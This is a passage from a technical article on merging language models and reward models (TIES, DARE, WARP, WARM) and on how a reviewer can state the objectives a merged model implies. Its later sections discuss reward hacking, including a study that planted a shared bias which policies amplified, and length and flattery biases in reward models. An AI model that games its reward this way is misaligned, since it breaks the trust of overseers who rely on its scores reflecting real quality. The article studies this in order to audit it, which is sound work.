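The result is multiplied by λ and added to the starting model's weights. The example below merges two parents with four weights each, keeping the largest half of each task vector.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A's change | 6 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Parent B's change | −5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
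| A after trimming | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B after trimming | −5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| TIES result | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The parents disagree on the first weight. A narrowly wins the vote, so the merge discards B's change. If A had trained a little less and its change were 4.9, the result would be −5 instead. The minimum of a weighted sum of bowl-shaped losses moves smoothly as the parents move, so no fixed μ's can reproduce this rule.

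Trimming causes a separate problem because TIES selects which changes to keep by their size. It may discard a small change to a weight on which the loss depends heavily and keep a large change to one that hardly affects it. Like trimming, Fisher merging gives a parent different coefficients for different weights, but it can still minimise a weighted sum because its coefficients follow the curvature.

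A TIES merge can still end up close to the minimum of some weighted sum. TIES chooses each parameter's sign from the combined trimmed changes, so to first order the merge usually still lowers the summed loss. For example, the TIES merge in *To Mix or To Merge* nearly matched the jointly trained model's benchmark scores. Yadav and colleagues found a larger gap in 2023. Their merged T5-large, which is small by current standards, averaged 76.9, against 88.1 for one trained on all the tasks together. The reviewer can't determine the μ's from the recipe alone and needs to test any proposed set on the merged model.

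DARE randomly sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p, regardless of the entry's size. It divides the remaining entries by 1 − p, which multiplies them by ten when p = 0.9. The developer then merges the resulting task vectors by addition or by TIES.

Averaged over many random draws, each entry keeps its original value. DARE followed by addition therefore has the same first-order reading as ordinary task arithmetic, plus noise. For one task vector added at full strength, the noise raises the expected loss by about

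½ × p/(1 − p) × (H₁₁τ₁² + H₂₂τ₂² + …)

where τⱼ is the task vector's jth entry and Hⱼⱼ is the loss's curvature along that weight. With p = 0.9 the factor p/(1 − p) is 9, so DARE needs small task vectors or a flat loss. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), which introduced DARE, reports that the models' internal representations kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the originals after losing 90% of the changes. Leaving out the rescaling usually made results worse. The record of a DARE merge should include p and the random seed, without which nobody can rebuild it exactly. If TIES comes afterwards, its sign vote removes the simple reading again.

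### Merging more than once

If a merged model differs from a jointly trained one because its parents drift apart, merging more often should reduce the difference. In *ATM*, Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned on several image tasks for ten epochs each. Merging after every epoch, and starting the next one from the merged model, gave an average accuracy of 88%, about 16 points more than a single merge at the end. They interpret the single merge as one very large step, which can overshoot the minimum of the joint loss.

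Repeated merging may still settle away from that minimum. In the one-weight example, if the parents take one step between merges, the process is joint training and settles at −1.4. With two steps it settles at −1.31, and with ten at −0.81. As the number of steps grows, the result approaches −0.5, the plain average of the finished parents. The number of steps between merges therefore affects the implied weights and belongs in the record.

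*Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (Im, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated merging on language models and reported losses as well as scores. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding and safety, and compared merging once with merging five times over the same number of training updates. Merging five times instead of once lowered the average of the four losses from 2.97 to 2.00 with task arithmetic, from 1.93 to 1.67 with DARE, and from 1.81 to 1.66 with TIES. The single task-arithmetic merge was therefore far from the minimum of the equally weighted sum of the four losses.

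Merging repeatedly also changed the balance between the goals. With task arithmetic, scores adjusted for each task's difficulty rose from 0.385 to 0.744 in mathematics but fell from 0.583 to 0.375 in instruction following and from 1.122 to 0.878 in safety. The natural way to restate either merge would be as an equal mixture of four losses, but that would hide this shift away from safety.

Im and colleagues also propose loss-gap balancing, which adjusts the coefficients in every round. For each task they measure how much lower the loss is for the newly tuned specialist than for the last merged model. If Gₜ is this gap, the task's next coefficient is

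λₜ = exp(Gₜ/s) / [exp(G₁/s) + … + exp(Gₖ/s)]

where s controls how strongly the method favours large gaps. For two tasks with gaps of 0.2 and 0.6 and s = 0.4, the coefficients are 0.27 and 0.73.

Fixed μ's can't describe coefficients that change from round to round, but a different formula can. If the specialists' losses count as constants, these coefficients are the ones that appear in the gradient of

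s × log[exp(G₁/s) + … + exp(Gₖ/s)]

which is a smoothed version of the largest gap. A reviewer could therefore state the objective as lowering mainly the loss of whichever task the merge currently serves worst. This is approximate, since the full method, METIS, also discards changes that too few tasks support. On three of four base models, METIS did better on its worst task than any single merge in the comparison. The paper claims this for all four, but its own table shows DARE ahead on Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.634 to 0.585.

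### Supervised and reinforcement-learned parents

The parents' training method also affects how much of their training survives merging. In one comparison in *Enough is as good as a feast*, merging with TIES lowered instruction-following scores by 28.7% when the parents were trained with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was only 0.3% when they were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rates each answer against others to the same prompt, and 2.5% and 2.6% with two other reinforcement learning methods. The gap was smaller on logic puzzles, where plain averaging lowered scores by 56% for the GRPO models and 65% for the supervised ones.

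Shorter task vectors probably explain much of the difference. For mathematics, the task vector had a length of 6.50 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. The gap in the gradient theorem grows with roughly the square of how far the parents move, so with similar curvature it would be about 70 times smaller for the pair trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the model's own answers gave a length of 2.36, which suggests that the source of the answers accounts for a good part of the difference in length. A supervised run that moves the weights less might therefore merge well too.

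The direction of a weight change matters as well as its length. The same paper reports that moving the weights as far as merging had, but in a random direction, hardly hurt either kind of model, whereas moving them towards the merged model hurt the supervised ones.

A reviewer most needs a comparison with joint training. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide one in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. They trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics, science, logic and code. The table gives the change in average score across six tests, in points, relative to the starting model.

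| Method | 1.5B, supervised | 1.5B, reinforcement | 7B, supervised | 7B, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | +5.5 | +9.3 | +3.8 | +6.5 |
| Joint training | +5.2 | +8.9 | +4.7 | +5.6 |
| Sum of task vectors | −9.2 | +6.6 | −16.4 | +3.3 |
| TIES | – | +8.0 | – | +5.1 |

At both sizes, the summed supervised model scored below the starting model on all six tests. By these scores, the merge is worse than the starting model under any positive weights on the four goals, so no such weights would account for it. The summed reinforcement-learned models kept much of what training had added, and the TIES merges scored within a point of joint training.

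Zhu and colleagues also report that the smaller reinforcement-learned sum retained 94.2% of the specialists' performance. That figure overstates how much of the training gain survived the merge, because the starting model would score about 80% on the same measure without further training. The sum kept 6.6 of the 9.3 points that reinforcement learning added, or 71%.

They attribute the contrast to geometry. The task vectors from reinforcement learning were almost exactly orthogonal across tasks, with cosine similarities around 0.00001, against 0.1 or more for supervised ones. Orthogonality doesn't rule out interference, since curvature can still link two orthogonal directions. Leaving one task vector out of the sum was a better test. It lowered the score on that vector's task by 7.1 points on average and raised scores on the other tasks by 0.6. With so little interference, the merged model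 would stay close to optimal under many different weightings of the four rewards. The reviewer can therefore include all four in the composite objective with some confidence, but can't determine their weights from this kind of evidence.

Plain averaging loses some of this advantage. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* examined three agents that different teams had trained by reinforcement learning from the same seven-billion-parameter model. Training had changed 3.2% of the weights in the coding agent, 46.2% in the tool-use agent and 54.3% in the long-memory agent. Where only one agent changed a weight, a plain average dilutes the change, as in the last section. A merge that kept such changes whole and averaged only the shared ones scored 64.8 on average, compared with 58.3 for task arithmetic and 60.0 for TIES. This kind of merge is therefore a better candidate than a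 plain average for restating as a sum of rewards.

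## Accounting for interpolation towards the starting model and for moving KL anchors

Developers often merge a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. This gives up part of what fine-tuning added in order to recover abilities that it damaged. A well-known version is WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and others introduced for image models in 2022. It computes

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁

where θ₀ is the starting model and θ₁ the fine-tuned one. This is task arithmetic with a single task vector and a coefficient below one. If θ₁ is a policy trained with a KL penalty, the penalty was already pulling it towards a reference, usually θ₀ itself. The natural way to restate the merge is therefore as the same reward with a stronger penalty. For a closely related kind of mixing, this restatement is exact.

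### Mixing log-probabilities

Write r(x, y) for the reward that an answer y to the prompt x earns. The policy π that maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty is then

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which for any policy π then equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π_β.

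Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use this formula to change the penalty without retraining. Taking logarithms and mixing the two policies gives

(1 − λ) log π_ref + λ log π_β = log π_ref + r/(β/λ) + a constant for each prompt

When rescaled to sum to one, these are the probabilities of the optimal policy for a penalty of β/λ. The share λ can also exceed 1, which corresponds to a weaker penalty than the one used in training.

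Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference model gives each 50%, and the better one earns 0.2 more reward. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the better answer odds of exp(0.2/0.1) = 7.4 to 1, or 88%. Averaging its log-probabilities with the reference's reduces the odds to 2.7 to 1, or 73%. Training with β = 0.2 would also give 73%, because exp(0.2/0.2) is 2.7.

The same algebra applies to several policies trained from one reference with the same β. Mixing their log-probabilities with shares λ₁ to λₖ, and giving the remaining share to the reference, produces the optimal policy for the reward λ₁r₁ + … + λₖrₖ. The merge coefficients are then the reward weights in the objective, without the curvature correction needed when averaging model parameters.

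All this assumes that training reached the optimum, and it holds only for the probabilities of whole answers. A language model has too many possible answers to rescale each one, so Liu and colleagues mix the logits (the scores that a model turns into probabilities) one token at a time, which is already an approximation. Suppose an answer has two tokens with two options each, the reference model gives every option equal probability, and only one of the four possible answers earns a reward, of 0.22. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives that answer a probability of 75%. An equal mix of the optimal policy and the reference gives it 50% when whole answers are mixed and 52% when the mixing is done token by token.

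### Estimating the penalty when the merge mixes weights

A merge mixes weights, not logits, which adds a second approximation. If the logits changed linearly as the weights moved from θ₀ to θ₁, the two kinds of mixing would be the same. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights little, so linearity is a reasonable assumption, but it can fail. Suppose the log-odds of the better answer are the product of two weights, both 0 in the reference and both 1.41 in the trained policy. The trained policy's log-odds are then 2, the same 88% as before. Halfway between the models, both weights are 0.71 and their product is 0.5, so the better answer gets only 62%. This is the optimum for a penalty of 0.4, twice what the formula gives.

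Liu and colleagues tested mixing both logits and weights. With a small summarisation model, they compared token-by-token logit mixing with retraining at penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01, and an automatic judge rated the two about equally. The gap between mixed and retrained models grew once λ exceeded 1 when they measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the summary people preferred. They also mixed the weights of Zephyr-7b, an open chat model, with those of its supervised starting point. This worked, but the weight-mixed models scored lower on a conversation test than the logit-mixed ones.

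A reviewer should therefore report β/λ as an estimate and check it by measurement. If a merged policy really maximises reward minus β′ times KL, a small step along the line between the parents can't improve that objective. The change in reward must then equal β′ times the change in KL, so

β′ = change in reward / change in KL

The reviewer makes two more merges, with λ slightly below and slightly above the developer's value, and measures each merge's reward and KL from the reference on the training prompts. In the two-answer case with mixed log-probabilities, moving λ from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the expected reward by 0.0079 and the KL by 0.039, so the ratio of reward change to KL change is 0.20, as expected.

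This gives the only penalty that could fit. To test whether it does, the reviewer needs a policy trained with a penalty near β′. If that policy has a higher reward and a lower KL than the merge, no penalty explains the merge.

The measurement matters most when the parent had no KL penalty, as in some recent training of reasoning models. The formula then gives 0/λ = 0 for every merge, however close it is to the starting model. The true optimum without a penalty would always give the best answer, and mixing it with the reference would change nothing. Real training stops long before reaching this optimum, so the merge behaves like a policy trained with some penalty, but that penalty can only be found by measuring the ratio. The same problem affects any parent whose training stopped early.

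### Measured sweeps between two parents

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) give a detailed sweep for mixed logits in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*. They added one layer to a supervised model and trained only that layer with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They then ran the network with and without the new layer and mixed the two sets of logits. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B as percentages. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to difficult requests, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

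| λ | Implied penalty | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 8.3 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 2β | 30.5 | 77.8 |
| 1 | β | 45.1 | 72.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.67β | 50.8 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 0.5β | 50.3 | 65.5 |

A reviewer could describe all five rows with one preference objective and five penalties. The objective needs no separate term to explain the falling mathematics score, since a weaker penalty preserves less of the supervised model's ability. The effect on mathematics scores differs between models, however. With Llama 3.1 8B, the GSM8K score rose from 57.0 to 60.7 at λ = 1 before falling to 54.7 at λ = 2.

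When developers merge a supervised model with a reinforcement-learned one, the supervised model isn't always the other's reference. In *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one of each from the same vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained the first to imitate long written-out reasoning and the second on a reward for correct, well-formatted answers, with β = 0.005. They then merged the two using linear merging, SLERP and TIES, with supervised shares of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

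The best merge was a linear one that gave the supervised parent a share of 0.25. It averaged 54.3 across five benchmarks, compared with 51.4 for the supervised parent and 55.1 for the reinforcement-learned parent. Weighting the parents' scores by their shares would give 54.2, so the merge traded one parent's strengths for the other's and gained almost nothing beyond that. Scores on individual benchmarks followed the shares less closely. On MMMU, a test of university subjects, the merge scored 53.7, almost the same as the supervised parent (53.6) and well below the reinforcement-learned parent (55.1), despite the latter's 0.75 share.

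If done in log-probabilities, this merge would be optimal for the same reward with a penalty of 0.005/0.75, or about 0.0067, and a reference that mixes one quarter of the supervised model with three quarters of the starting model. The penalty isn't in units of the raw reward, because the training method, GRPO, divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers. Measuring β′ also avoids this problem.

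A purely supervised parent has no β to rescale, but its merge with the starting model can still be compared with a model trained on a stated loss. In *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on financial questions, which lowered its score on a financial benchmark. An equal merge of the fine-tuned and starting models scored 3.0 points above the fine-tuned model and 0.9 points above the starting model. Self-distillation, using a loss that gave 20% weight to the training examples and 80% to matching the starting model's output probabilities, scored 2.8 points above the starting model.

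If the two terms have equal curvatures, the formula for averaged parents implies that an equal merge gives them equal weights. The two methods therefore probably differed in how strongly they held the model to its start, as well as in whether anyone minimised the loss. A merge with 80% of the starting model would match the self-distilled model more closely.

### How WARP works

WARP, short for weight averaged rewarded policies, combines interpolation towards the start with two other uses of averaging. Rame, Ferret and colleagues (2024) describe it in *On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies*. Rame also led the work on rewarded soups. With the settings used for most of the experiments, WARP has four steps:

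1. Train two policies separately from the same start, each with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 against an anchor (another word for the reference). The anchor is a moving average of the policy's own weights. After every training step it becomes 0.99 × anchor + 0.01 × policy.
2. Merge the two policies by SLERP, one layer at a time.
3. Interpolate towards the start, so that the result is 0.7 × start + 0.3 × merged model.
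4. Use this result as the start of the next round.

The final output is a line of models between the original supervised model and the last SLERP merge, and the developer picks the one with the balance of reward and KL they want.

WARP applies the SLERP formula given earlier to task vectors instead of whole weights, then adds the result to the starting model's weights. SLERP on whole weights would have been nearly a plain average, because the angle between them was close to zero. The angle between the task vectors was close to 90 degrees, even though the two runs differed only in prompt order, so each task vector's halfway coefficient is 0.71. The merged model is therefore in the same direction from the starting model as a plain average, but 1.41 times as far away.

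In the third step, taking 0.3 of a SLERP merge puts 0.21 of each task vector into the new start. With a plain average, the developers would have needed a share of 0.42 to get the same weights. SLERP's coefficients add up to 1.41, which puts the merge further from the start and corresponds to a penalty of β/1.41. This fits the experiments, in which SLERP raised the reward and slightly increased the KL, while a plain average mainly lowered the KL.

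When WARP merges more than two policies, it adds them one at a time, giving the mth policy an interpolation weight of 1/m. The policies don't end up equally weighted, even though the method is called "uniform". For three task vectors at right angles, the coefficients are 0.61, 0.61 and 0.50, with the smallest for the policy merged last. Merge order had little effect on performance in the experiments, but it still belongs in the record of the merge.

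### Why a moving anchor has no fixed objective

At each step, a WARP run has an ordinary objective, the reward minus 0.1 times the KL from the current anchor. The anchor then moves towards the policy, so the next step has a slightly different objective. The starting model makes up 37% of the anchor after 100 steps and only 5% after 300. From then on, the penalty keeps the policy close to recent versions of itself and no longer directly to the starting model.

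In the two-answer case, the first optimum gives the better answer log-odds of 2, or a probability of 88%. If the developers then made that policy the new anchor and trained to the optimum again, the log-odds would rise to 4 (98%), and another round would raise them to 6 (99.8%). After n rounds, the policy would be optimal for a penalty of β/n against the original reference. With more rounds, this penalty would approach zero and the policy would approach one that always gives the answer with the highest reward. How much the original reference still influences the policy therefore depends on when training stops.

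WARP's anchor moves gradually, but the same reasoning applies. If the policy reached the optimum against the current anchor at every step, and log-probabilities averaged as weights do, the effective penalty after t steps would be

β / (1 + αt)

where α is the rate at which the anchor moves. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this is 0.05 after 100 steps, 0.01 after 900 and 0.001 after 9,000. Real policies lag behind, so their effective penalty falls more slowly.

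The experiments are consistent with this. With a fixed anchor, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01, while with the moving anchor it kept rising. Rame, Ferret and colleagues also found that lowering α to 0.005 had much the same effect as raising β to 0.2. The formula predicts this for long runs, where the penalty depends almost entirely on β/α.

A reviewer who copied "β = 0.1" into the composite objective would therefore overstate the pull towards the starting model by a factor of up to about 90 after 9,000 steps. The accurate entry is the update rule: "Each step raised the reward minus 0.1 × KL from the anchor, after which the anchor moved 1% of the way to the policy. The run lasted 9,000 steps, starting with the anchor at the supervised model." Each later round of WARP needs its own entry because the anchor restarts from that round's starting weights.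 The reviewer can also add the final policy's measured KL from the supervised model and the β′ estimated from neighbouring merges, labelled as descriptions of the result.

Moving anchors predate WARP. Reinforcement learning for control tasks often updates its reference, and some versions of direct preference optimisation use a moving average as the reference. A reviewer who finds a KL penalty in a pipeline should check whether the reference stayed fixed.

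### WARP on Gemma and in later models

Rame, Ferret and colleagues tested WARP on Gemma 7B, a 2024 Google model, using conversation prompts and a large reward model. They ran five rounds, with 9,000 training steps in the first, 7,000 in each of the next two and 5,000 in each of the last two. Because a policy that has moved far from its starting model can exploit flaws in the reward model, they also compared WARP's answers side by side with those of other models. An answer scored from 0.5 (slightly better) to 1.5 (much better), or from -0.5 to -1.5 if it was worse. The table gives the average scores.

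| Model | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's own release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, first round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, third round | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, fifth round | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The moving anchor alone only matched the existing release, and the first round of merging added 0.06 to 0.07. That round used two training runs instead of one, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. Independent runs seem to matter, because averaging four late checkpoints of a single run before interpolating brought no improvement. The third-round model beat Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six standard benchmarks, with the largest gain on GSM8K, from 55.6 to 66.8. But the release came from a different training process, so these gains can't be attributed to merging alone.

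Interpolating towards the start gave better combinations of reward and KL than stopping either training run early. The KL rose almost in proportion to the merged model's share. But in the two-answer case, a share of one half gives only a third of the full KL, which is another reason to measure the penalty instead of relying on β/λ.

The paper also reports merging two policies trained on different rewards. Policies from later rounds wrote longer answers than those from the first round at the same KL, a common result of reward models that score longer answers higher. The team therefore trained one policy with a penalty of 0.0005 times the answer's length and merged it by SLERP with a policy trained without the penalty. The merge reduced the length problem and improved the trade-off between reward and KL. If averaging weights had the same effect as averaging log-probabilities, the implied reward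 would include half the penalty, 0.00025 times the length, and so would match neither training reward.

Gemma 3 is the clearest later case of a released model using WARP. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* names an improved version of WARP, but Google's *Introducing Gemma 3* mentions only "a combination of distillation, reinforcement learning, and model merging". Neither gives a reviewer enough detail to fill in the update rule, and "improved" suggests that the 2024 settings may no longer apply. The Gemma 3 entry should name the method and say that the anchor's update rate, the number of policies, the starting model's share in the interpolation and the number of rounds are undisclosed.

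## Accounting for averaged reward models

An averaged reward model supplies the reward for the next stage of training. That stage's stated objective is the expected score from the averaged model minus the usual KL penalty, and the reviewer can copy it unchanged into the composite objective. The record lacks an objective for the averaged reward model itself, because no training run produced it.

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model preferred one answer (y⁺) to the other (y⁻). The loss for a pair is

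−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Each parent lowered this loss on some set of pairs, but nobody lowered it for the merged network.

The reviewer should therefore record the merged network as the reward, along with β and any rescaling of the scores, and in a second entry record each parent's preference data, labellers and training settings. Writing "human preferences" as the reward would hide any difference between what the labellers preferred and what the merged network scores highly. A policy can exploit that difference (reward hacking), so that its scores keep rising while the quality they should measure stalls or falls.

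### How WARM makes and merges its parents

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, weight averaged reward models. The parent models share their pre-training and start with the same final layer, which produces the score. They differ in the order of their training data, the learning rate, the dropout rate (the share of the network that training randomly switches off) and the starting checkpoint, taken 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps into one supervised run. The team trained ten such models, ranked them by accuracy on unfamiliar summaries, and took plain averages of the best two, the best six and all ten. The ranking belongs in the record because it decided which parents entered the merge.

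If the parents lie close together, averaging their weights is nearly the same as averaging their scores. Let φ̄ be the average of the parents' weights φ₁ to φ_M, and let g be the gradient of the score at φ̄. Each parent's score is then approximately

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + g · (φᵢ − φ̄)

The deviations φᵢ − φ̄ sum to zero, so averaging over the parents leaves only r(φ̄), the merged model's score. To this approximation, the next stage maximises an equal mixture of the parents' rewards, and the objective weights equal the merge coefficients without correction for curvature. In four comparisons, each with two parents, the accuracy of averaged weights closely followed that of averaged scores. A reviewer using this description should check it on answers from late in the policy's training, because those are the least like the reward models' own data.

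Averaged weights nevertheless did slightly better than averaged scores on unfamiliar data. To explain this, Ramé and colleagues analyse a simplified network whose first layer selects features of an answer and whose second layer weights them. If each training run learns a feature with probability p, averaging the scores of many runs gives that feature a weight of p, while averaging their network weights gives it p², because averaging scales the feature by p in each of the two layers. Suppose two parents both learned to reward accuracy and one also memorised a quirk of its data. Averaging scores would give the quirk half its original weight and averaging network weights would give it a quarter, while accuracy would keep its full weight in both cases.

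Real networks won't follow these powers exactly, since the argument assumes that features don't overlap and that each run learns a feature completely or not at all. More importantly, p measures how often runs learn a feature, not whether the feature is a good reason to prefer an answer. The weight of a sound but subtle criterion that one run in five learns would fall from 0.2 to 0.04, while a mistaken preference for long answers that every run learns would keep a weight of 1. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this and expect WARM to reproduce a reliance on length if all the models it averages have one.

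### The summarisation experiments

The experiments used models from PaLM, an older Google family, and summaries of Reddit posts. A large PaLM model, prompted to imitate human judges, labelled the preference pairs, and much smaller PaLM models served as reward models and policies.

In one test, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and merged two reward models trained on the result. The merged model agreed with fewer of the swapped labels than its parents did on average, and with more of the correct ones. Averaging the parents' scores did not reduce this memorisation of swapped labels in the same way. But merging two parents removed only a small part of the memorisation. In the main example, the merged model still agreed with roughly 45% of the swapped labels. It judged about 77% of new pairs correctly, so without any memorisation it would have agreed with only about 23% of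 the swapped labels.

In the main test, the team trained policies against the reward models and checked for reward hacking by scoring the policies' summaries with a larger reward model not used in training. With a single reward model as the target, this score rose and then collapsed. With WARM, it rose higher and collapsed later. Using ten parents instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra parents were less accurate. Averaging the scores of two reward models gave less protection than averaging their weights, and the team did not try averaging the scores of more models because of the compute required.

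The PaLM labeller also compared summaries directly. A policy trained for 3,500 steps on the six-parent average won 99.8% of comparisons with the supervised model and 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. The best KL penalty for WARM was weaker than for a single reward model, so developers who adopt WARM may also change β.

These results are good evidence that averaging reduces errors that differ between parents. They provide little evidence about shared errors, because the same labeller supplied the training preferences and judged the final summaries. If the labeller favoured long summaries, every parent could learn that bias, and the labeller would then rate longer summaries as better in the final comparison.

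### When every parent learns the same mistake

Suppose each parent's score equals the answer's true quality plus an error c that all parents share and an error of its own with variance s². If the individual errors are unrelated, the average of M parents has an expected squared error of

c² + s²/M

With c = 0.5 and s = 1, this is 1.25 for one parent and 0.42 for six, and it never falls below 0.25 however many parents are averaged. A policy trained on the six-parent average has less error to exploit, but the shared error makes up 60% of the total, up from 20% with one parent.

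Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, created a shared error of this kind. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model so that its good answers often contained the word "AI" and its poor answers usually didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in 41% of the resulting preference pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did.

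The researchers trained four kinds of reward model on these pairs: a single ordinary model, WARM, InfoRM and RRM. InfoRM restricts how much information about an answer the reward model can use, and RRM adds artificial pairs to break accidental correlations. They tested each model on 1,000 new pairs of similar answers with and without "AI", then used it to train the policy. Before this training, 19% of the policy's answers contained the word.

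| Reward model | Preferred the "AI" answer | Highest share of policy answers with "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 76.9% | 100% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% |

WARM did not stop the bias from growing, and the share of "AI" answers rose much faster with it than with InfoRM or RRM. However, WARM's answers beat the starting policy's more than 90% of the time, compared with 64% for InfoRM and 70% for RRM. In this dataset, InfoRM and RRM limited the use of the word "AI" but also lost much of the quality improvement that came with it.

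Averaging seems to have given WARM the strongest preference by keeping the shared preference and removing much of the noise that sometimes hid it. On average, the "AI" answer scored 0.61 higher with the single reward model and 0.64 higher with WARM. These averages are close, but if the differences follow a bell curve, the percentages in the table imply a standard deviation of about 0.83 for the single model and 0.35 for WARM. This comparison is rough because every reward model has its own scale.

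A bias can also grow when the reward model lacks it. Hahm and colleagues tested four reward models from other developers, which scored the answer without "AI" higher in roughly 70% to 87% of the similar pairs. When they used these models to pick the best of up to 16 answers from the biased policy, the share containing "AI" still rose, because those answers were better in other ways. So a reviewer who sees a trait spread during training can't assume that the reward model favours it.

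To find out whether a merged reward model favours a trait such as flattery, the reviewer can use the merged model and each parent to score pairs of answers that differ only in that trait. If every parent scores the flattering version higher, the merged model very probably will too, and the composite objective should list flattery among the traits the reward favours. If only one parent does, the merged model's preference should be weaker, but the reviewer still needs to measure it.

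Hahm and colleagues introduced the bias deliberately and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. A small amount of biased data may be enough to cause it. When they mixed biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset at a rate of 5%, an unmerged reward model amplified the word about as much as before. They did not repeat this with WARM, but a consistent error in 5% of the pairs could well survive averaging better than random errors in 25%.

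### Comparisons with other methods in 2025

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared WARM with methods that rescale a single reward model's scores. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on each reward for one pass through the data. The table shows the length-corrected rate at which a judge preferred each trained model to the supervised model it started from.

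| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, unchanged scores | 0.1% |
| WARM, five parents | 60.7% |
| Single reward model, scores rescaled to their running range | 67.0% |
| Single reward model, PAR | 70.8% |

PAR, the paper's proposed method, replaces the score r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference answer. WARM prevented complete collapse here, but so did two simpler changes to a single reward model. Since all the figures come from the same point in training, they partly measure how long each method delayed reward hacking. Fu and colleagues report that PAR has little effect on the quality of the best checkpoint.

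Developers can combine PAR with an averaged reward model. The record then has to include both, because PAR changes how much reward the policy gains from a better score. Going from one to two points above the reference adds 0.15 to the reward, while going from five to six adds only 0.004.

In the tampering study, WARM's scores varied a little more than half as much as the single reward model's. If the training method doesn't standardise rewards, the same β constrains the policy almost twice as strongly with WARM. A reviewer comparing the β's of two pipelines should therefore also compare the spread of their rewards.

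*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows an indirect comparison between averaging reward models' weights and averaging their scores. On Llama 3 8B, its own method, EPPO, beat WARM, which averages weights, in 43% to 57% of comparisons across four test sets and lost 11% to 23%. On every set, EPPO beat a plain average of several reward models' scores more often than it beat WARM, winning 52% to 66% of comparisons, which suggests that averaging weights worked better. An ensemble that used the lowest score did better than WARM on two sets and worse on two. A KL penalty without averaging did about as well as WARM overall.

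InfoRM also did well against WARM on ordinary preference data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained with InfoRM and a related penalty won 47% to 67% of comparisons with WARM and lost 8% to 20%, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. All three papers propose rivals to WARM, and their own methods may have been tuned more carefully. Their results still cast doubt on WARM as a general solution to reward hacking.

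### Parents with different preference data

WARM's parents all learned from one dataset. When the parents learned from different datasets, the merged reward model may not be equivalent to one trained on all the data together. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested a similar case in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote answers, a seven-billion-parameter model compared them in place of human labellers, and a new reward model learned from the comparisons. Averaging the weights of all the reward models so far did about as well as using only the latest one. Training one reward model on the data from every round did best.

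The reward models in the main comparison had only 70 million parameters, so larger ones might behave differently. Wolf and colleagues also initialized the final layer randomly. If that layer differed between rounds, averaging would have been harder than in WARM, where all the parents start with the same final layer. Still, the result is a reason to test a model trained on the combined preference data before listing the loss on that data as the merged model's loss.

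Some parent models have no preference loss. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) describes merging a text reward model with a model that processes images and text, to get a reward model for answers about images. The developers chose the merge settings using 400 examples from a dataset of preferences about images. The record of such a merge should include the text preferences used to train one parent, the ordinary training of the other, and the 400 examples, which influenced the reward although no training step used them.

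### Averaged reward models in released systems

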